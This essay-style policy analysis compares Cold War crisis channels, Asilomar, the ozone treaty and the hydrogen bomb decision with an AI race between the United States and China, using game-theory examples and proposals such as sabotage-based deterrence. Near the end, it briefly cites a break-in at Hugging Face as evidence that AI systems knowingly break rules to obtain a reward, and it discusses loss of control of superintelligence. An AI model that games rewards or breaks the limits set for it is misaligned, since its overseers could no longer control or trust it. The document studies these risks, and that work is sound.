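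The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices through the centres under the New START arms treaty between 2011 and early 2023. Most were about moving or counting weapons, so the total is better evidence of how well the centres kept treaty records than of how many crises they prevented. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START and stopped sending the treaty's notices. It said it would still announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement, even while it was fighting Ukraine and the United States was arming Ukraine. This fits Stein's distinction well, since Russia suspended its part in the agreement that limited its weapons but kept to the one that made its missile tests less alarming.

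Advance notice of a launch can prevent a false alarm only if it reaches the radar crews. Norway told Russia beforehand about a scientific rocket launched on 25 January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian crews. They reported a possible missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. The Russians decided within minutes that the rocket was no threat.

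None of this shows how many wars the agreements prevented. When a war does not happen, there is no clear record of why. Leaders in 1967 had strong reasons to be careful even without a hotline, and the missile crisis ended peacefully although messages were slow. Where historians can show that a message corrected a misunderstanding, as with the planes sent to the *Liberty*, they cannot show that the misunderstanding would otherwise have led to war.

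### Why China has been slower to answer

The United States and China have similar arrangements on paper. In 1998 they set up a direct line between their leaders and signed an agreement for their militaries to consult about safety at sea. They added a defence telephone link in 2008 and voluntary rules for encounters between ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015.

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. American diplomats and commanders telephoned officials they knew in China, but for hours nobody would discuss the collision with them. The two presidents had no early conversation over the leaders' line. Chinese officials, like Soviet officials in 1967, were reluctant to speak before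 their leaders had agreed on a position.

China suspended several military talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The talks began to resume only after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. A channel that either side can close to express displeasure may be unavailable when it is most needed. This will also matter for the AI incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026.

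China is reluctant about crisis channels and safety rules partly because it believes that American patrols near its coast cause the danger and that such measures only make it easier for the patrols to continue. American officials say that Chinese officials have compared crisis channels to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that accidents would be avoided if foreign warships and aircraft stayed away from waters near other countries.

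Changing the two warships' scores shows why this view is coherent. Suppose each captain scores 3 if both give way, and a captain who gives way alone scores only 2. The game is now chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down. Both still fear a collision, but a government that wants the other side to leave can exploit that fear, and it loses some leverage if encounters become safer. Stein points out that an agreement for both sides to give way in chicken is not self-enforcing, because each would gain by pressing on while the other gives way.

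The Soviet navy also used risk to discourage American ships, but by 1972 it had a large fleet following American carriers around the world, so safety rules protected its own surveillance too. The United States patrols near China far more often than China patrols near the United States, so Beijing has less to gain from the same rules. That could change as the Chinese navy sails further from home. The existing rules have had limited effect so far. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. This is one side's count, and Beijing blames the patrols.

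### A shared fear without a slower race

Moscow and Washington could agree more easily because a false alarm might set off either side's nuclear forces and their ships might collide. They accepted the same duties, which cost very little compared with the weapons themselves, and neither had to give up any military capability. When a proposal would have required one side to give some up, as with fixed distances between ships, that side refused it.

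Kennedy hoped that the hotline would lead to wider agreements, and arms limits often did come soon after measures to prevent accidental war. The test ban came within weeks of the hotline agreement, the first SALT limits eight months after the accidents agreement, and a treaty abolishing medium-range missiles less than three months after the agreement on the risk reduction centres. But officials were usually negotiating the limits at the same time as these measures, so better relations may explain both. The centres did make later treaties easier to run by passing on the notices they required.

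Stein was pessimistic about going further. In *Realism, Liberalism, and Strategic Choice*, he argued that arms races are fundamentally competitive and that arms control can resolve them only when one state will accept a somewhat inferior position. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing for 23 years after the hotline memorandum. A government that announces a missile test a day in advance alarms its rival less, but it still carries out the test and learns from it.

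## Whether past precaution needed security framing

Governments adopted both the arms limits of 1963 to 1972 and the measures against accidental war for security reasons. We cannot tell from these cases whether governments need a security reason to hold back, or whether having one is enough. Such a reason is not necessary if there is even one clear case of restraint without security framing, and it is not enough if governments have ever used that framing and not held back.

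The table sorts some well-known cases. A case counts as security framing if the people who shaped the decision argued mainly that the survival of a nation or of humanity was under threat.

| | Restraint followed | Little or no restraint followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly security framing | Test ban (1963), Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | International control of atomic energy (1946), hydrogen bomb (1950) |
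| Mainly other framing | Recombinant DNA guidelines (1976), Montreal Protocol (1987, disputed), bans on blinding lasers (1995) and landmines (1997) | Leaded petrol (1925–26) |

### Genetic engineering and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. The virus could make human cells in a dish cancerous. Other scientists urged him to stop, and he called off the experiment in early 1972, according to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010).

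Two years later, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They based the request on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They named no enemy, and compliance was voluntary.

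About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) records that the organisers had not sought official representatives from governments and that participants voted by show of hands. Some participants were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous in case the pause became a permanent ban. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. This approach is an almost pure example of riskification. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench.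 At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on leaving. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, were to wait.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, made the decision with the health secretary's approval. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) says the rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and applied to NIH's own laboratories and everyone who received its money. It says they were meant to protect laboratory workers, the public and the environment from infection, while acknowledging that nobody knew of a hazardous organism that the technique had produced. NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone else. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate researchers whom NIH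 did not fund, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them. NIH began to relax the rules within a few years, as experiments made the worst feared outcomes look unlikely.

The scientists feared outside regulation as well as an epidemic. Lawyers at the conference warned that if researchers did not take the lead, "there would be others who would step in", as one participant told Michigan Public (2025). Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks that participants accepted reform because they expected harsher federal rules otherwise. Researchers impatient to return to work therefore had a selfish reason to accept limits, which required little of them beyond delay and better equipment.

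The organisers also deliberately kept security off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that they knew many participants were worried about biological warfare but expected the subject to cause overreaction. They justified the omission by citing the Biological Weapons Convention. The organiser David Baltimore later admitted that they had believed, "somewhat naively, that there was a treaty that everyone held to" (quoted in Jacobsen, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War*, 2026). The Soviet Union had already begun its secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

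Asilomar is good evidence that scientists and officials can limit research without a security argument. But the scientists could ignore the military question partly because they thought the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which Nixon defended on security grounds, had settled it. Their rules made an accident in an American university less likely but had no effect on a government that wanted dangerous organisms.

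### Disagreement over the ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later tightened this to an almost complete phase-out.

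Sears counts the campaign to save the ozone layer as at least a partial success for humanity framing. Everyone on earth was exposed to the danger, scientists raised the alarm, and the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer while they were still adversaries. E-International Relations' *Beyond Apocalypse* describes apocalypse as a common theme in writing about environmental crises, and counts ozone depletion among them.

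The treaty's language is much calmer. Its preamble refers to "adverse effects on human health and the environment" and to "precautionary measures", and does not mention survival. The American negotiators came from the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency. Inside the Reagan administration, officials argued over whether preventing skin cancers and cataracts was worth a treaty's cost to industry. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. The president's economic advisers concluded that the benefits would far exceed the costs, and the Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none. The treaty limited production and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Other possible explanations for the result include substitutes for CFCs, support from industry and growing scientific agreement.

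Private records from 1986 and 1987 could settle the question, especially those of people who changed their minds. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed further controls until 1986 and then supported an international limit. The British government also resisted deep cuts before accepting them. If their papers show that they came to fear for human survival, Sears is right, but if the papers are about cancer, lawsuits and market share, the treaty belongs with ordinary health and trade regulation. It would also help to know whether Soviet and Japanese officials heard the same arguments as American ones. The available evidence from the American debate favours the health and trade reading, though a reasonable person could code a danger to everyone's health as humanity framing.

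### Banning weapons because they are cruel

Lawyers and campaigners have persuaded governments to give up some weapons on humanitarian grounds. These arguments concern the suffering of individual soldiers and civilians, and don't depend on a threat to a nation's survival.

Blinding lasers are the clearest example, because governments banned them before any army had used them widely. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, brought together doctors, psychologists and military experts between 1989 and 1991 to study how deliberate blinding would affect victims. It then argued the weapons would cause suffering out of proportion to their military use. The United States resisted a ban until September 1995, when the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. The next month in Vienna, governments adopted a protocol banning them.

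The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and may still aim lasers at an enemy's optical equipment even if doing so accidentally blinds someone. The ban also protected American pilots from a weapon that poorer armies could have bought cheaply, so it had some security value for the United States, even though its advocates argued that the weapons were cruel.

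The preamble to the 1997 landmine treaty begins with the casualties of anti-personnel mines, which "kill or maim hundreds of people every week". Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed the usual disarmament talks, where any government could block agreement, and invited willing governments to write a treaty within about a year. Campaigners and mine survivors also took part. Axworthy called this "human security", but he meant the safety of individuals, not the survival of a community, so the case does not count as security framing in the sense used here.

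In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China did not. American officials had wanted an exception for the mines protecting South Korea, and the other governments refused it. Finland, which shares a long border with Russia, joined only in 2012. Mines were as cruel as before, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided that they might need them. Their withdrawals from the treaty took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

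### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many American officials expected. Some of them wanted to respond by building the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody yet knew how to make one. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked for an opinion from its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientific advisers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. The committee met on 29 and 30 October to consider whether the commission was doing enough for "the common defense and security" (General Advisory Committee, 1949), so the question of the Super reached it as one of national security.

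All eight members present at the General Advisory Committee's meeting opposed a crash programme to build the H-bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage, in a passage reprinted in Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further in a separate statement. They made a securitizing move on behalf of humanity by calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" and a danger to humanity as a whole, and they wanted the president to invite other countries to join in renouncing it.

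The committee also made practical arguments. A hydrogen bomb programme would take scientists and raw materials away from atomic bombs that were known to work, according to Time's *A Matter of Energy*. If the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb and used it, the majority wrote, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The advisers thought restraint would be safe for both the nation and humanity, so they did not ask the president to choose between them.

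Very few people heard these arguments. David Lilienthal, now the commission's chairman, sent Truman the commissioners' views in November. His covering letter shows that he did not give copies to the secretaries of state or defence (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Three of the five commissioners opposed the bomb. Lewis Strauss, in the minority, wrote to Truman that the country must be as well armed as any possible enemy. Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told Truman that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called renouncing the weapon "foolhardy altruism".

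Events made the second group easier to believe. Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin, and Mao Zedong's forces had won in China. York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, recalls that these events seemed to people in the West to create a single hostile bloc. Truman met Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence on 31 January 1950. By one official's account, the meeting lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said the United States had no choice. In public he explained that the country must be able to defend itself against any possible aggressor. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb three years later.

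Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, later argued that Oppenheimer's committee had been right because the United States could have waited and still caught up quickly after a Soviet test, relying on its atomic bombs as a deterrent in the meantime. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both may be right, since American restraint could have been safe even if the Soviet Union went ahead. According to Milestone Documents, Oppenheimer dropped his opposition after a workable design appeared in 1951, largely because he thought a Soviet bomb was inevitable.

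The hydrogen bomb decision shows that even the country's best-informed scientists could not secure restraint by warning of a danger to humanity. It also shows that a successful security claim can produce the opposite of restraint, since Truman accepted that the survival of the United States, rather than that of humanity, was at stake. The case does not show what would have happened if he had accepted the scientists' warning. Climate change is better evidence of that, since leaders accepted a similar warning without taking emergency measures.

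### What separates the cases

Military value best separates the cases where restraint succeeded from those where it failed. Genetic engineers at American universities had no weapon to give up, CFCs were used as refrigerants, and few generals wanted weapons that blinded people permanently. The countries that gave up landmines mostly thought they could defend themselves without them, and several changed their minds when they no longer believed this. American leaders thought the hydrogen bomb might decide a war. Oppenheimer's committee disagreed, so its dispute with the Joint Chiefs was partly about the bomb's military value and partly about its danger to humanity.

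Rivalry by itself matters less. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and the Soviet Union signed the Montreal Protocol. Rivalry blocked restraint when each side expected the other to gain an advantage from the same technology. The number of actors matters even less. Only two countries were likely to build a hydrogen bomb soon, so agreement should have been easier for them than for the dozens of governments that negotiated over CFCs and landmines.

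The cost of restraint matters even where nobody has a military interest, as leaded petrol shows. In 1925 its American maker suspended sales after workers died producing the lead additive, and the Surgeon General called a conference of doctors, officials and companies. As with Asilomar, there was a pause, a meeting and then a committee of experts, but this committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The fuel was very profitable, and its wider harm was slow and hard to prove. Governments began to remove lead from petrol only in the 1970s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Remembered successes can therefore mislead. Uchaev and Kvartalnov note that scholars have generally neglected failed securitizations, and Hurlbut (2025) calls Asilomar a "near-mythic" model in *Taking responsibility*.

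Governments and scientists can therefore restrain a technology without security framing, but they have done so under fairly easy conditions. Asilomar and Montreal are reasonable precedents for a technology whose main danger is accident or pollution, whose users can keep most of the benefit under the rules, and from which no government expects a decisive advantage over a rival. Whether a technique meets these conditions can depend on where it is used. Recombinant DNA met them in American universities but not in Soviet weapons laboratories. If rival governments expect a technology to decide a war, the hydrogen bomb is the closer precedent, and rules like the 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA will probably cover only the technology's civilian uses.

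## How a race turns security into a reason to speed up

Truman decided to build the hydrogen bomb once his advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build one too. A government in that position can join a race without wanting one. John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. When a state takes steps to protect itself, other states feel less safe and respond in kind, and all of them may end up in more danger.

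Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when states cannot tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into a rival's. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments might each think they were ahead and enter a crisis expecting to win. Some analysts fear that AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry a rival's nuclear missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect them. Even if he is right, a government that believed its deterrent was about to fail would have a reason to strike early.

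### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two equal states must each decide whether to race towards a powerful AI system or hold back. The numbers are invented for illustration. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains W = 10 and its rival loses L = 20. Racing may also cause a catastrophe, in which each state would lose D. The probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent with one racer (p1) and 20 per cent with two (p2), because two racers cut corners to beat each other. A lone racer's expected score is therefore W − p1·D, and its rival's is −L − p1·D. If both race, each has an expected score of −p2·D.

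| Cost of catastrophe (D) | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Hold back 0, race 5 | Hold back −25, race −10 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 150 | Hold back 0, race −5 | Hold back −35, race −30 | Do what the rival does |
| 300 | Hold back 0, race −20 | Hold back −50, race −60 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

When D is 50, both states race and score −10, although both could have scored 0 by holding back. This is Stein's dilemma of common interests. When D is 150, a state no longer gains by racing alone, because the expected damage of 15 exceeds the prize of 10. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race to avoid the loss of 20. When D is 300, a state does best by holding back even if its rival races, because joining in would add 30 to the expected damage.

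Racing alone stops being worthwhile when D exceeds W/p1, which is 100. Joining a rival's race stops being worthwhile when D exceeds L/(p2 − p1), which is 200. National framing raises W and L by emphasizing the gains from victory and the losses from defeat. If it doubles W and L, both thresholds double, and racing is again the best choice when D is 150. Humanity framing raises D. Either framing can change a government's choice without any change in the technology, because governments act on what they believe.

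Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on trust. At a D of 120, a state should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. At 150 it needs to be more than 50 per cent sure, and at 180 more than 20 per cent. A warning about catastrophe can therefore make an agreement easier even if neither government would hold back unconditionally. But both governments have to believe the warning. If one believes D is 300 and the other believes it is 50, the first will hold back while the second races.

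Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) get similar results from a more detailed model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which covers a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. They assume a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. By their formulas, two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest could sustain a mutual pause if losing control were at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning was good. Each would pause regardless of what the other did only if losing control were at least about nine times as bad. These figures assume that the rivals are fairly sure of what it takes to build superintelligence. If their uncertainty about this doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

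The model also covers unequal rivals. A state that is well ahead may pause because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind it uses the pause to try to overtake. The 15 per cent figure is a weak point because Roussel and colleagues based it on surveys in which AI researchers guessed at the odds of disaster. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

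### How much safety racers give up

The worked example fixes the chance of catastrophe in advance, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets the racers choose how much risk to run. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

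A successful system is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 minus e, where e is the level of enmity. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The latter case is an extreme form of national framing.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ divided by e times the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, and when skill matters less relative to risk-taking. The table applies the formulas with μ set to 2.

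| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% chance of disaster | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Knowing every team's capability usually makes the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. A leader whose lead is at least e takes every precaution, but one with a rival close behind takes almost none. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't adjust their precautions to the size of their lead. However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if every team knows all the capabilities than if each knows only its own.

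The Cold War measures against accidental war reduced danger by giving each government more information, specifically that its rival was not attacking. In the model, by contrast, teams learn how far ahead or behind they are, which tempts them to cut corners. This result concerns knowledge of capabilities and does not suggest that governments are safer knowing less about the risk of disaster.

The model makes strong assumptions. Precautions always slow a team down, each team chooses only once, all teams are equally hostile to each other, and only the winner's precautions matter. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than a rival's success at full enmity, and that every team is already competing. It therefore leaves out the high values of D at which states would hold back. It explains well how a race can go wrong once it has begun, but not why states would start one.

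### Whether talk of a race starts one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2018 that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even when nobody is racing, because it discourages careful debate about how to develop AI and can prompt the supposed rival to speed up. A real race would add pressure to neglect safety and could lead to conflict. They urged researchers to describe AI as something countries could develop together for the common good.

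Securitization theory helps explain how this could happen, because a speaker cannot choose who listens. Werner (2024) points out in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that American companies address their warnings about China to officials in Washington, but Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders accept that the loser will be permanently subordinate, they have reason to catch up or to obstruct the American effort. Their response then seems to confirm the warning. Werner thinks companies talk this way partly because fear of China attracts support from both American parties. She also believes some executives are sincere, and she shares their view that AI is too powerful for a rival to have the advantage.

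Governments have raced before against rivals who were not really competing. The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German atomic bomb. By late 1944, American investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued. In 1960, Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs showed the next year that the United States was ahead, but his administration still planned a force of about a thousand new long-range missiles.

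These cases show that the race framing can persist after the facts no longer support it, but they are weaker evidence that talk of a race makes the other side speed up. Werner cites a $47.5 billion Chinese semiconductor fund, announced in May 2024, as a response to American pressure. But it was the third such fund in a decade, so Chinese leaders wanted their own chip industry well before American AI companies began warning about China. American restrictions on chip exports probably also alarmed Beijing more than speeches did.

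### Whether a race defeats its own aim

Some critics accept that countries are rivals but argue that racing would leave a country less safe. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two assumptions behind the case for racing also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and put their survival first.

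If China saw the United States approaching such a system, it would have reason to attack American data centres before the work was finished. The United States could avoid this by hiding the project, but something that large would be hard to hide. China might also hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave the United States time for safety work. Preventing China from stealing the system would preserve the American lead but give China more reason to attack.

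Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the United States finished first, only a very rapid jump in capability could give it a decisive lead, because rivals would keep pace with gradual progress. A rapid jump would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people who commanded it would have overwhelming power over other Americans, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

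Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, like the worked example at a D of 150. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer scores 2 and its rival 0. On these scores, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. Inspection would therefore not have to be perfect, but it would have to show compliance without exposing military secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this tension the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman expect the huge data centres needed for superintelligence to stand out from ordinary AI, unless developers learn to spread the work over many sites or to do it with much less computing power. But the companies closest to building such systems also sell general-purpose models, which already makes work on superintelligence hard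 to separate from ordinary AI.

The conclusion depends heavily on the chosen scores. In another example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will race. Restraint makes sense only if an agreement reduces the chance that China will build the system. The argument also applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to strengthen armies and economies gradually can want to stay ahead without falling into the trap.

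Rendall and colleagues doubt that a rival would attack for now. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over research that seems harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

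In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the claim that a country must drop its safety rules to win. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, rules slow developers down much, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. On the lead, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. On whether rules slow developers, he argues that clear requirements reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. He thinks deregulation would harm security by making disinformation and biological weapons easier to produce and, later, by leading states to deploy systems they cannot control.

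The evidence for these points is uneven. The figures on the performance gap end in early 2025, and the gap could reopen. They are also based on the quality of chatbots' answers, which is a poor measure of military advantage. Much of the research on regulation and innovation that Abiri relies on concerns environmental rules. His argument is strongest against removing safeguards that impose little burden. A requirement to test a model for a few weeks can be worth keeping even in a close race, but a long pause would need a different defence.

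### The argument that a lead buys safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve very fast. Katzke and Futerman quote his view that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't".

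He argued that a lead would make AI safer. With a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, the United States could spend an extra six months on safety at the most dangerous point and build defences against any new weapons. He thought a treaty would be unstable, because either side could break out of it quickly and each would fear that the other was about to. He therefore wanted companies to guard their work against Chinese spies and the government to take charge of a national project. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he thought it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if China accepted rules on safety and proliferation.

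The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports part of this argument, because in it the leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead. Anthropic's revised policy of pausing only if it has a significant lead follows similar reasoning.

Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, replied to Aschenbrenner that summer. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity", and argued that Aschenbrenner had made America the thing to protect and China the threat. In Sears's theory, attempts to protect humanity fail under this framing. Futerman also objected that Aschenbrenner had rejected a pause almost without argument. A national project would need enormous sums that governments would probably spend only in an emergency, so declaring an emergency could bring the danger closer. He doubted that a security establishment told that its survival depended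 on winning would slow down once it was ahead.

He thought an agreement might be easier than in 1946, because nobody has superintelligence yet and neither side would have to give it up.

The best reply to Futerman is that states respond to incentives as well as to framing. If a secret project could succeed within months, a treaty would be fragile however leaders described the danger. Critics must therefore show that the alternative to racing is safer, not merely that racing is risky. History cannot settle this, because rivalry may explain the failures Futerman blames on framing. He answered that, besides signing a treaty, governments could regulate AI without treating it as an emergency. That would leave them more options, but it would not stop a determined rival.

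Aschenbrenner's argument requires the leader to keep its lead and then use it for safety. The closest precedent is discouraging, because the United States kept building atomic bombs while it had a monopoly on them. Unlike an atomic bomb, however, an AI could act against its owner, so a state that feared losing control of its AI would have a selfish reason to stop and check that it was safe.

### Using the threat of sabotage to restrain a race

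Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think national rivalry could produce restraint. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that saw a rival trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence could sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and then, if those failed, by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, neither side would try to gain one. They recommend agreeing in advance on how such a conflict could escalate and building data centres far from cities. They deny advocating attacks and present the threat of sabotage as a situation that may soon exist and that governments could make more stable.

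In the worked example, a state that races alone when D is 50 gains 5. Suppose its rival would wreck the project with probability k, leaving the racer with a loss of 10. The racer's expected payoff is then 5(1 − k) − 10k, which falls below zero once k passes one third, so racing alone can be a bad choice even when sabotage is uncertain. This holds even if neither government cares about humanity, because each is protecting itself from the other.

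MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, so a government must decide when ordinary AI research has become a bid for dominance, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that nobody could mistake. Because current tests are imprecise, the government could strike too early or wait too long. The rival might also rebuild or keep copies of its model elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a programme, and that China and the United States could both answer a physical attack with nuclear weapons. A threat that is not credible will not stop a race, and carrying it out could cause the war that Katzke and Futerman fear.

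The two proposals overlap. Katzke and Futerman also think that fear of war might be enough to enforce an agreement, and both proposals require each government to see what the other is building. But Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build superintelligence and to check on each other, while MAIM could work without a treaty.

### Which facts are in dispute

The incentives to race or to attack depend heavily on whether superintelligence would be sudden and decisive. If AI spreads gradually, the prize for winning is smaller and there is less reason to do either. If a small lead could quickly become permanent, W and L rise, but so does the danger of losing control. Speakers who stress how powerful the technology will be therefore strengthen both framings, and the listener's choice between them depends on which danger seems more likely.

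Experts disagree widely about the chance of losing control. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, cited by Roussel and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Rendall and colleagues cite the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules to get a reward. The break-in makes loss of control more plausible, but it does not show how often a much more capable system would behave this way or whether better training would prevent it.

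Aschenbrenner's case also depends on how long a lead would last. Soviet spies obtained important secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its strict security, and a trained AI model is a set of files that a thief can copy. If developers cannot protect those files, racing leaves both sides with a dangerous system and no time to make it safe. If they can, a lead is more valuable, which also gives the rival more to fear.

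It also matters whether China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues say that it does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, the United States could still hold back without falling behind, and racing might prompt China to race too. But if China is already racing, holding back alone would bring the loss L, so the United States would need a verifiable agreement with China before it could hold back.

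## How competition with China shaped American AI policy

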